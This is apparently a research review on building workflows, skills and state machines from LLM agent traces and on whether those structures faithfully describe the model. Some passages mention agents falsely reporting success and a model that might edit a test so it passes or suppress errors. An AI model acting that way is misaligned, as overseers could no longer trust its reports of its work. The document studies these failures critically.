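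In the other failure, the workflow made all the right changes, then reread the account and confirmed them. But it never made the call that marks the task complete, so AppWorld counted the task as unfinished. This might be like solving a customer's problem but leaving the support ticket open. Every trace ended with that call, but the compiler had apparently treated it as the agent's way of ending its own session and not as part of the task. Comparing the account data alone would not reveal that the call was missing.

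Even the input a workflow should take can be ambiguous. Three compilations of the same traces required three different sets of input, because a trace doesn't show which values the user supplied and which the agent looked up. All three were reasonable, but a program written to call one of them could not call the others. The researchers had to specify the input themselves.

The alarm workflow compiled from a single trace shows that reproducing a past run can establish little. The compiler had the same job, but the workflow failed on 6 of 10 held-out instances. It still passed 59 of the 80 tests for those instances, so counting tests instead of finished tasks would have made it look much better. Even the score of 30 out of 30 with all the traces is compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%.

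### Skills that pass on a retry

Guo and colleagues admit a skill to the skill library only if it succeeds on held-out tasks. SKILL-DISCO runs each new skill and checks that the code works, that the specified result holds afterwards and that the skill saves the agent actions. If a skill fails, the language model uses the feedback to rewrite it. The system discards any skill that still fails after a fixed number of retries.

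Retries make the test easier to pass. Suppose a flawed skill has a 20% chance of passing because the test tasks happen to avoid its flaw. If the model writes four such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 59%. The feedback can also lead the model to fit the code to the test tasks. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their benchmark scores on separate tasks, but a company that judged its skills only by the acceptance test would probably overestimate them.

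SKILL-DISCO's accepted skills ran more reliably than those from Agent Skill Induction, the earlier system that adds skills one run at a time. On ALFWorld, none of SKILL-DISCO's skill calls caused errors, compared with 75.3% of Agent Skill Induction's. On WebArena, the rates were 21.5% and 33.9%, so a skill that has passed its tests can still fail often on live web pages. These rates count only execution errors. The accepted library includes the household search that mistakes "open" for a pen, which returns a wrong answer without causing an error.

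Another accepted skill has an unreliable test for success. It fills in a form to post a message on a forum, clicks the button, and reports success if the next page contains the word "submitted" or "created". It would therefore report success if the forum rejected the message and returned to a list of older posts marked "submitted by" someone, and failure if the message went through but the page used neither word. GPT-4o wrote both the skill's specification and its code, so the same misunderstanding could easily appear in both. A better check would look up the new post in the forum's database.

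### Grading evidence of success

An agent that reports its own success may be wrong, and a skill based on its run would pass on the mistake. Zep Agent Skills therefore stores the reported outcome of each run separately from the evidence for it. It grades that evidence as none, a report from the agent itself, or independent confirmation from a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. Only successful runs with independent confirmation can support a new skill. Chalef and colleagues work at Zep, so their paper is a company's account of its own product.

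Zep sets the grade according to who submits the evidence. If a support agent reports that it has refunded a customer, Zep records this as the agent's own report, even if the agent describes it as independent. If the company has registered its payment system as a verifier and that system confirms the refund, Zep grades the evidence as independent. Zep treats a retry as part of the failed attempt, so one task can't count as several pieces of evidence. If two confirmations conflict, Zep won't use the run automatically.

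This makes false claims harder to make, but the company still has to choose a good verifier. Chalef and colleagues point out that Zep confirms where a result came from, not whether it is true. If a registered test suite had a bug that let a broken program pass, each pass would still count as strong evidence.

Zep also requires each claim in a skill to cite events from the runs behind it. Ordinary code confirms that the events exist, and a language model judges whether they support the claim. A failed run can support a warning, but not a step in the procedure. However, Zep never runs a new skill before making it available, because that would require a sandbox and access to each customer's tools. Customers can run their own tests and require a person's approval, but by default a skill that no agent has used can go live automatically after one confirmed success.

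Zep then keeps a record of confirmed successes and failures when agents use the skill. It measures trust by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. After *n* successes and no failures, this is approximately

*n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

Three successes out of three give a trust value of 44%, and ten out of ten give 72%, so even a skill that works every time needs many uses to reach a high value. Even then, the record doesn't establish that the skill caused the successes, since agents might have completed the same tasks without it.

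In the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted tasks from three benchmarks, Zep made skills from Opus's successful attempts, and three cheaper models attempted the same tasks. The skills raised success in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus had solved. On banking tasks, success rose by 17.0 points where Opus had succeeded in all four attempts and by 0.6 points where it had never succeeded. These results support reusing a strong model's work when the same task recurs, but they are weak evidence about new tasks.

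ALFWorld is a proper held-out test because the skills came from other games in other rooms. With skills from its own successful runs, Qwen3-8B improved from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the prompt included a solved example of the right type of task, the skills raised its score from 74.6% to 82.8%. So the skills can help on new household tasks, though one solved example of the right type provides much of the same benefit.

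### Testing edits to a rule base

Kintsugi tests each change to its knowledge base before the change takes effect. The knowledge base contains typed entries, including facts about objects, the conditions and effects of actions, and rules for choosing the next action. A language model edits these entries between runs. During a run, an ordinary program uses them to choose every action, so the agent makes no model calls.

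In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the agent carries an object to a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The model finds the part of the knowledge base responsible for placing objects and proposes a new rule that the agent should open the destination if it is there with the object and the destination is closed. A program checks the form of the edit, for example that it refers only to conditions that exist, and confirms that the new rule base runs.

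The edit must then pass two sets of tests. The focused tests cover the problem it is meant to fix, which here is placing things in closed containers. The protected tests cover behaviour that should not get worse, such as using open containers. Kintsugi accepts the edit if

- the protected score doesn't fall, and
- the focused score rises, or stays the same while another measure chosen in advance improves, such as the number of invalid actions.

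Suppose the old rules pass 3 of 10 focused tests and 38 of 40 protected ones. The check accepts an edit that passes 8 focused tests and still passes 38 protected ones, but rejects an edit that passes all 10 focused tests and only 37 protected ones. This is stricter than Li and colleagues' tolerance of two points per repair. But if the protected score is an average, an edit can break one protected case and fix another without lowering the score. Requiring every protected case that passed before to pass again would prevent this.

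The final rules solved all 134 unseen ALFWorld games and every task in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, but succeeded only 52% of the time on WebShop. All the accepted edits had passed the same kind of tests, so the tests can prevent a rule base from getting worse without making it good enough. Cao and colleagues call these tests a verification gate, but they cover a finite set of cases and prove nothing about any others.

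### Checking every reachable state

Model checking covers the other cases if someone can describe the whole environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to the choices of five small open models without building a structure from traces. The method starts with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every result.

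One test environment is a frozen lake of 16 squares, with four holes and a frisbee in the far corner. An agent moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The program describes the starting square and prompts the model for a move. It then adds every square that move could lead to, prompts the model for a move from each, and repeats this until no new squares appear. The model's choices now define a complete Markov chain, from which a second program, Storm, calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a hole.

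The table gives the probability of disaster in the lake and two other environments. The last row is for a policy that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
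| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's perfect result on the lake shows why the choice of property matters. Its policy was provably safe, but it could reach only four squares and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven, so it never reached the goal. The number of possible moves between those four squares also exactly matches that of an agent that always tries to go up and slips back and forth along the top edge. Checking a second property, the probability of reaching the frisbee, would have shown this failure.

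The result also depends on the software around the model. DeepSeek's taxi never ran out of fuel, but two of the model's answers were invalid, and the program can replace an invalid answer with a default action. Storm therefore checked the combination of the model, the prompt and the code that reads the answers. A change to any of them would require a new check.

Scale is the main obstacle. The largest case that finished had 691 states and took about 11 minutes, or roughly a second per state. DeepSeek, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the lake's 17 states. Newer models would probably choose better moves, but they would still have to answer once per state.

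The method also assumes that the model's choice depends only on the current state, and that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers ensured the second condition by fixing the random seed. An ordinary agent's choice depends on its whole transcript, so each transcript would count as a separate state. With ten possible results at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ transcripts, and checking them at one second each would take about three trillion years. There is also no complete list of what a real website might return.

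Checking a structure would be far quicker than checking the model. Cho and colleagues' machine for SWE-agent has only 25 states, so Storm could answer a question about it almost immediately. The answer would apply to the agent only if the machine included everything the agent could do. In a typed workflow, the engine ensures this for the order of steps, because a run can't leave the graph. A machine that only describes past runs doesn't limit what the agent does next.

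## Whether the structure is faithful to the model

Suppose a reviewer builds a state machine from 200 household traces and finds that the agent always looks in drawers before it looks on shelves. That finding could support three different claims about the model:

- It looked in drawers first in those 200 runs.
- It would look in drawers first in a kitchen it has never seen.
- It looks there first because it expects small objects to be in drawers.

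Now suppose the game lists drawers before shelves in every room, and the agent just works down the list. The record of the 200 runs is accurate, but replaying them can't establish what the agent would do in a new situation. The prediction also holds in any new kitchen with the same kind of list, so a held-out test on such kitchens would confirm it. However, predicting the agent's choices in familiar situations can't establish why it makes them. Here the explanation is wrong, and the prediction fails as soon as a game lists the shelves first.

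*ATLAS* faces the same limits with its security-testing agent. On one practice machine, the agent lists its own permissions, finds that it is allowed to do anything, and takes control. The researchers ask whether this always works, which replies influence the agent, and why it often makes another check when it already has all it needs. They can answer the first question for the runs they observed, because every path in their learned chain ended in success. They infer that the list of permissions probably influences the agent, because success follows within two steps 40% of the time. But they are only guessing from the order of events, and the same pattern could appear if the agent always listed its permissions early and then ignored them. They write that they "do not know exactly why" the agent makes the extra check.

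### The same weights in another setting

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces in which the agent wrote Python code and its variables persisted between turns. The agent had to inspect items with hidden values and weights, then choose a valuable set under a weight limit. The researchers tested it on 25 new tasks, both in this setting and in one that wiped its variables after every turn, and varied how many tool calls it could make per turn. They scored the agent by the share of the best possible value it achieved.

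| Tool calls allowed per turn | Variables kept | Variables wiped |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

With 80 calls, the agent could inspect everything again within one turn, so losing its variables mostly made it use more tokens (4.4 times as many). With 25 calls, it ran out partway through, lost its variables and started again. It made 681 inspections per task but reached only about 26 different items, and in 23 of the 25 tasks it used all its turns.

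A state machine built from runs with variables kept would not show this loop. More traces of the same kind would not reveal it either, because the loop depends on a combination of settings that those traces don't include. May and colleagues also changed the instructions and examples in the prompt to suit each setting, so the wiped variables may not explain the whole difference. A larger model might also detect the problem and print its notes. Even so, the result is a clear reason to treat a structure as a description of a model together with its tools, prompts and limits, rather than of the weights alone.

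### What successful runs leave out

Most systems in this field learn only from successes, which can be a small part of what an agent does. In the WebArena traces that Cho and colleagues used, 13.4% of 8,337 runs succeeded, so a structure built from successes would leave out about 7,200 runs. For SWE-agent, the published overlap between their machines for successful and failed runs implies that the machines share 13 transitions, so the one for successes lacks 47 of the 60 transitions found in failures. Many of those come from quirks in how the software parsed the logs.

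Leaving out failed runs matters less for some purposes, such as predicting the agent's next step. In retail customer service, gpt-4.1-mini predicted the next step correctly 52.2% of the time with a machine built from all runs and 50.3% with one built only from successful runs, in the same format. With 1,095 predictions, that gap could be chance. Successful and failed runs on these tasks use the same transitions, so leaving out the failures removes little information about the next step, but it does remove the information about how often the agent fails.

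A structure that avoids the model's mistakes is more useful to the user but describes the model less faithfully. García-Carrasco and colleagues' alarm workflow was correct on the one held-out instance that their agent failed, so anyone who used the workflow to predict the agent would have been wrong about that instance. Repairs to a Gated Behavior Tree have a similar effect, because a successful repair steers the agent away from gpt-4o's mistakes and so makes the tree less like the model that produced the logs.

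### Who names the steps

Cho and colleagues label steps by fixed rules, but many other systems use a language model, whose labels often include a purpose. If an agent opens a test file and the step is labelled "inspect the failing test", a reader will assume that the agent wanted to understand the failure. The agent might have been checking how the project imports its modules. The label is another model's guess at the reason, based on the same trace the reader could have read.

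In *ATLAS*, DeepSeek V4 Flash both produced the runs and labelled them. It received each complete run when labelling, which could introduce hindsight. If the agent uses a piece of information to take control at step 9, the labelling model may label that information "exploitable" at step 5 because of what happened later. The learned chain would then show that exploitable findings lead to success, partly because the success influenced the label.

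Researchers could test for this by hiding the later steps when labelling each one. They could also have a second model label the same runs to see how much the chain depends on the labeller. The paper reports neither check. It also doesn't compare the chains with new runs by the same agent, so its evidence covers the agent's behaviour only in the labelled runs.

### Four models and one machine

Cho and colleagues' customer service traces came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. The researchers take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine more than the model does. If they are right, the machine isn't faithful to any one model in particular.

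However, the pooled machine would probably have scored 1.000 even if the models had behaved very differently. It keeps nearly every transition that any of them made, so it combines all their habits. Suppose one model always looks up a booking before changing it, and another changes it straight away:

- careful model: user → look up → change
- hasty model: user → change

A machine built from several runs of each model, careful and hasty, allows both sequences and replays every run perfectly. A machine built only from the careful model's runs would replay one step out of two in the hasty model's runs, giving a fitness of 0.5.

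Fitness also doesn't measure how often a model takes each route. Suppose one model looks up the booking first 90% of the time and the other 10%. With enough runs, their separate machines would be identical, and each would replay the other model's runs perfectly. But out of 100 bookings, the first model would change 10 without looking them up first and the second would change 90, which is the difference that matters to a safety reviewer.

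In the same data, the machine built from successful customer service runs had exactly the same structure as the one built from failed runs. If the transitions don't distinguish success from failure, their similarity across four models is weak evidence that the models behave alike.

The paper's appendix reports a better test. The researchers built a machine from one model's runs and replayed another model's runs through it. They did the same with their failure predictor and measured its AUROC.

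| Tasks | Fitness: same model / another model | Failure prediction: same model / another model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 / 0.962 | 0.926 / 0.773 |
| Retail | 1.000 / 0.972 | 0.749 / 0.681 |
| Telecom | 1.000 / 0.990 | 0.956 / 0.905 |

So the models differ even by this permissive measure. A shortage of data can't easily explain the difference, because machines built from just as many runs replayed new runs by the same model almost perfectly. The difference is small, though. By comparison, replacing a random tenth of the activities in a trace lowered fitness to between 0.63 and 0.82 on the datasets tested. But the average can hide serious mismatches in individual runs, since a fitness of 0.962 could mean that one run in thirteen stops matching halfway through.

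The failure predictor lost more, especially on airline tasks, which suggests the models fail in partly different ways. It also uses message length, so some of the loss may only reflect that one model writes more than another.

Some of what the four models share certainly comes from the software. In the airline tasks, once the agent sends a message, it can't call a tool until the customer replies, so any model would produce the transition from message to reply. Randomly generated traces constantly break such rules, so the machine may be rejecting them only because it has learned the rules of the conversation.

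A useful control would be an agent that picks at random among the actions the software allows. Any features its machine shared with GPT-4.1's machine would not be evidence about GPT-4.1. The score of 1.000 for the pooled machine is very weak evidence that tools and tasks matter more than the model, though Cho and colleagues may well be right about this, and the experiment with wiped variables supports it.

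### Nine workflows for three tasks

Even for a single model, different structures can perform equally well. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled each of their three AppWorld tasks into a workflow three times from the same traces. All nine workflows solved all ten held-out instances of their task, but the three for following artists had 20, 15 and 19 steps, and the three for removing songs had 13, 15 and 13.

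The workflows also differ in where they use a model. One song workflow interprets a phrase like "before 2021" with ordinary code, while the other two use a model to decide which comparison the user means. A reviewer who wanted to know whether the original agent used judgement to interpret that phrase would reach different conclusions from different workflows, although all three come from the same traces. The researchers call the result "a family of equivalent programs", which is a fair description for a user who only wants the right songs removed, but the reviewer can't read any single workflow as an account of how the agent works.

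State machines have the same problem. On the WebArena traces, Cho and colleagues' method produces a machine with 25 states and Alergia produces one with 149. Both machines replay held-out runs with a fitness of 1.000, so we can't use fitness to judge which is closer to the agent.

To choose between the competing structures, researchers need cases where the structures disagree. More traces of the same kind wouldn't help, because the structures agree on them. For instance, researchers could ask for the removal of "anything that came out while I was still at school, so up to 2015". The code written for "before 2021" might fail on this wording, while a workflow that asks a model might handle it. Running the original agent on the same request would then show which workflow predicts its behaviour better, but not whether the agent and that workflow reach their answer in the same way.

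### When the structure is the policy

Li and colleagues have a good reply to most of these doubts. Their tree directs the agent, so it doesn't have to resemble what the model would do by itself. They write that "the reusable object is GBT, not a particular model's weights". Similarly, nobody calls a surgical checklist unfaithful for not describing how a surgeon would work without it. On this view, a reviewer should ask what the whole system will do, and can find the answer in the tree.

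The reply works best for compiled workflows. One of the song workflows never calls a model, so it has no model to misrepresent. The reply works less well for a Gated Behavior Tree, because some runs leave the tree and the model still chooses the actions within each macro.

For uncovered runs, where the tree doesn't control the whole sequence of steps, Li and colleagues compare the number of tasks solved with and without it:

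| Test | Uncovered tasks | Solved with global gates only | Solved with the repaired tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 23 | 23 |
| WebArena | 179 | 32 | 34 |
| GPQA | 121 | 67 | 71 |

The tree makes almost no difference to success on these tasks, which fits Li and colleagues' decision to claim no control over them. A reviewer therefore can't learn how the system behaves on these tasks by reading the tree. The reviewer also can't reliably tell in advance which tasks they will be.

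On covered tasks, the program compares only two sentences, the model's proposal and the description of a macro. Suppose the model proposes to "make the date parser accept an empty string", and the program matches this to the macro "edit the function and rerun the test". The model could then add a proper check for empty strings, hide every error the parser raises, or edit the test so that it no longer fails. The proposal and the path through the tree would be the same in all three cases. The gates would probably allow all three too, because they are ordinary edits inside the project.

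The published figures suggest that the model keeps a lot of freedom. With the repaired tree, gpt-4o still attempted an average of 4.9 high-risk actions per coding task, compared with 6.8 without the tree or gates. The gates blocked 0.5 of the 4.9, so the agent carried out about 4.4 high-risk actions per task. The model wrote the content of these actions, which the tree doesn't specify. Most were probably harmless, since the category includes every file edit and program launch.

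Changing the model while keeping the method fixed shows how much this freedom matters. On WebArena, where all three models used the tree, the two 8B models completed little more than half as many tasks as gpt-4o. If the tree were the whole policy, the three scores would be about the same. Even gpt-4o failed 85 of the 430 covered coding tasks in the main test, although every step had matched a macro in the tree. The results don't show whether the tree had the wrong steps or the model carried out the right ones badly.

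The reply therefore replaces one question about faithfulness with another, which is whether the model follows the macro. Li and colleagues could check this fairly easily. Their program already records which tools each stored macro used and what it changed, so it could compare those records with what happens when the model carries out the macro. If the records distinguished test files from source files, the comparison would reveal cases where the model carried out a macro for editing a function but changed only a test file. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

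### An earlier standard

Researchers working with smaller neural networks could test a structure against its source more directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The network might play the video game Pong, moving a paddle to return a ball.

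VIPER first records the network's choices during play and fits a tree to them. The tree's mistakes lead to positions the network would never have reached, so the recorded games contain no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, computes the network's choice in each position the tree reaches, adds these choices to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times.

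It also gives more weight to positions where a mistake is costly. The network estimates the future score for every action, and the weight of a position *s* is

weight(*s*) = highest estimate in *s* − lowest estimate in *s*

The weight is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates for the possible moves. For example, if the ball is far away and the estimates range from 0.60 to 0.62, the weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and they range from −0.40 to 0.60, the weight is 1.00, so copying the network correctly matters 50 times as much. In Atari Pong, the resulting tree matched the network's perfect score.

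A tree with a perfect score can still differ from the network, since the weighting allows differences where the choice hardly matters. The two may also reach their choices in different ways. But the method tests the tree in situations that the tree's own choices lead to, which replaying old traces can't do.

Researchers could do something similar with an LLM agent by restoring the environment and transcript from some point in a run and asking the model for its next step. Li and colleagues already collect much of the necessary data, because gpt-4o proposes a step at every node the tree leads it to. They could count how often the tree chose the macro closest to that proposal and how often its success rates overrode the model, but they don't publish these figures. Gross and colleagues went further in their model checking and made a query for every reachable state, but that isn't practical for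 a website.

Copying the weighting would be harder because an LLM doesn't come with an estimate of the future score for each action. Researchers would have to continue the task several times from each option to find out which disagreements lower the score most.

### Changing what the agent has stored

If a stored procedure guides an agent, removing, corrupting or replacing it should change what the agent does. Several experiments come close to testing this, but most measure the agent's success instead of its choices.

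*ATLAS* compares small models with and without its learned chains. The success rates show only part of the effect, which is clearer when we look at which practice machines each model solved at least once in five attempts. The researchers number the machines from 1 to 13 and leave out number 4.

| Help from the learned chain | Machines solved by Ministral 8B | Machines solved by Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
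| None | 3, 6 | 5 |
| List of the most common steps | 13 | 2, 13 |
| Short strategy | 13 | 5, 13 |
| Longer guide | 13 | 1, 2, 8, 13 |
| One suggestion at a time | 3, 7, 8, 13 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 13 |

With the short strategy, the 8B model succeeded in 5 of 60 attempts, compared with 3 without it. All five successes were on machine 13, where the model had failed every time without help, so it evidently did respond to the strategy even though its total barely changed. It no longer solved machines 3 or 6, but these losses are less certain because it had succeeded there only three times before.

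These comparisons test the effect of adding a structure, but they don't test a wrong one. Giving the model the strategy for machine 13 while it worked on machine 2 could have separated the effect of the strategy's content from the effect of having any plan. A model that follows its instructions should try the wrong approach, at least at first. If it did equally well with either strategy, the content of the strategy would have contributed little to its success.

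Experiments that remove stored content, such as Wang, Zhou and colleagues' random hiding of skills, suggest that agents depend on it more for some tasks than for others. When Lei and colleagues removed the instructions from their reasoning tools, Gemini's score fell by almost half on meeting planning but barely changed on murder mysteries. Someone who reads the murder mystery tools to learn how Gemini solves the cases could therefore be misled.

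The clearest example of corrupted experience is the FlashScript instructions, which accidentally copied a mistake from a run. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with these instructions than with none, which suggests that it followed them even where it would have done better on its own. But this evidence comes from one template, and the researchers hadn't planned it as a test, so they had no version with only the mistake corrected.

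An intervention can also change an agent's behaviour without changing whether the agent completes the task. The nine compiled workflows reach the same result by different steps, and an agent could too after somebody edits its library. Researchers therefore need to record the agent's next step after each change, as well as whether it finishes the task.

### Tests that would settle the matter

**Predicting held-out choices.** Researchers could take a 25-state machine, choose 20 transcripts for each state and ask the model for its next step five times per transcript. That takes 2,500 model calls, fewer than many of the experiments described here used. The transcripts should come from new kinds of task as well as familiar ones. They should also include situations that the structure leads to but the original runs never reached, as in VIPER. The test should score only the model's own choices, not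 tool replies or user messages.

Asking the model for its next step five times from the same point shows how predictable it is. If it edits a file 70% of the time and searches 30%, even a perfect description of the model can predict that step correctly only 70% of the time, so a structure that is right 68% of the time is close to the limit. If a structure predicts well on the transcripts it was built from but badly on new ones, it is a record of past behaviour and not a reliable guide to what the model would do in other situations.

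**Comparing models with the tools fixed.** A structure that is faithful to one model should predict that model better than it predicts others. Cho and colleagues have runs by four models on three sets of customer service tasks. They could build a machine from each model's runs and measure how well its probabilities predict the choices of all four models on tasks not used to build it. This would distinguish a model that looks up a booking 90% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, which fitness does not. If each machine predicted all four models equally well, that would greatly strengthen the case that the tools and tasks determine the structure. Adding the agent that acts at random would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from the software's rules.

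To test whether a structure that directs or advises an agent affects what the model does, researchers could delete a step, replace it with a wrong one, or swap in a step from another task. An irrelevant text of the same length would serve as a control. They would need about 80 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in how often the model takes a particular next step. In a Gated Behavior Tree, they should also check what the model does inside the replaced macro, since the program could follow the new path while the model keeps doing what it would have done without the change.

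To find out why the model acts as it does, researchers also have to change the situation. In the household game, they could list the shelves before the drawers. If the agent now starts with the shelves, it was following the list. If it still goes to the drawers, they can rule out that explanation, but others may remain. For the security agent, they could replace the list of permissions with one that allows nothing. Each test can rule out a particular reason, but somebody has to think of the reasons first, because a trace doesn't show which ones are worth testing.
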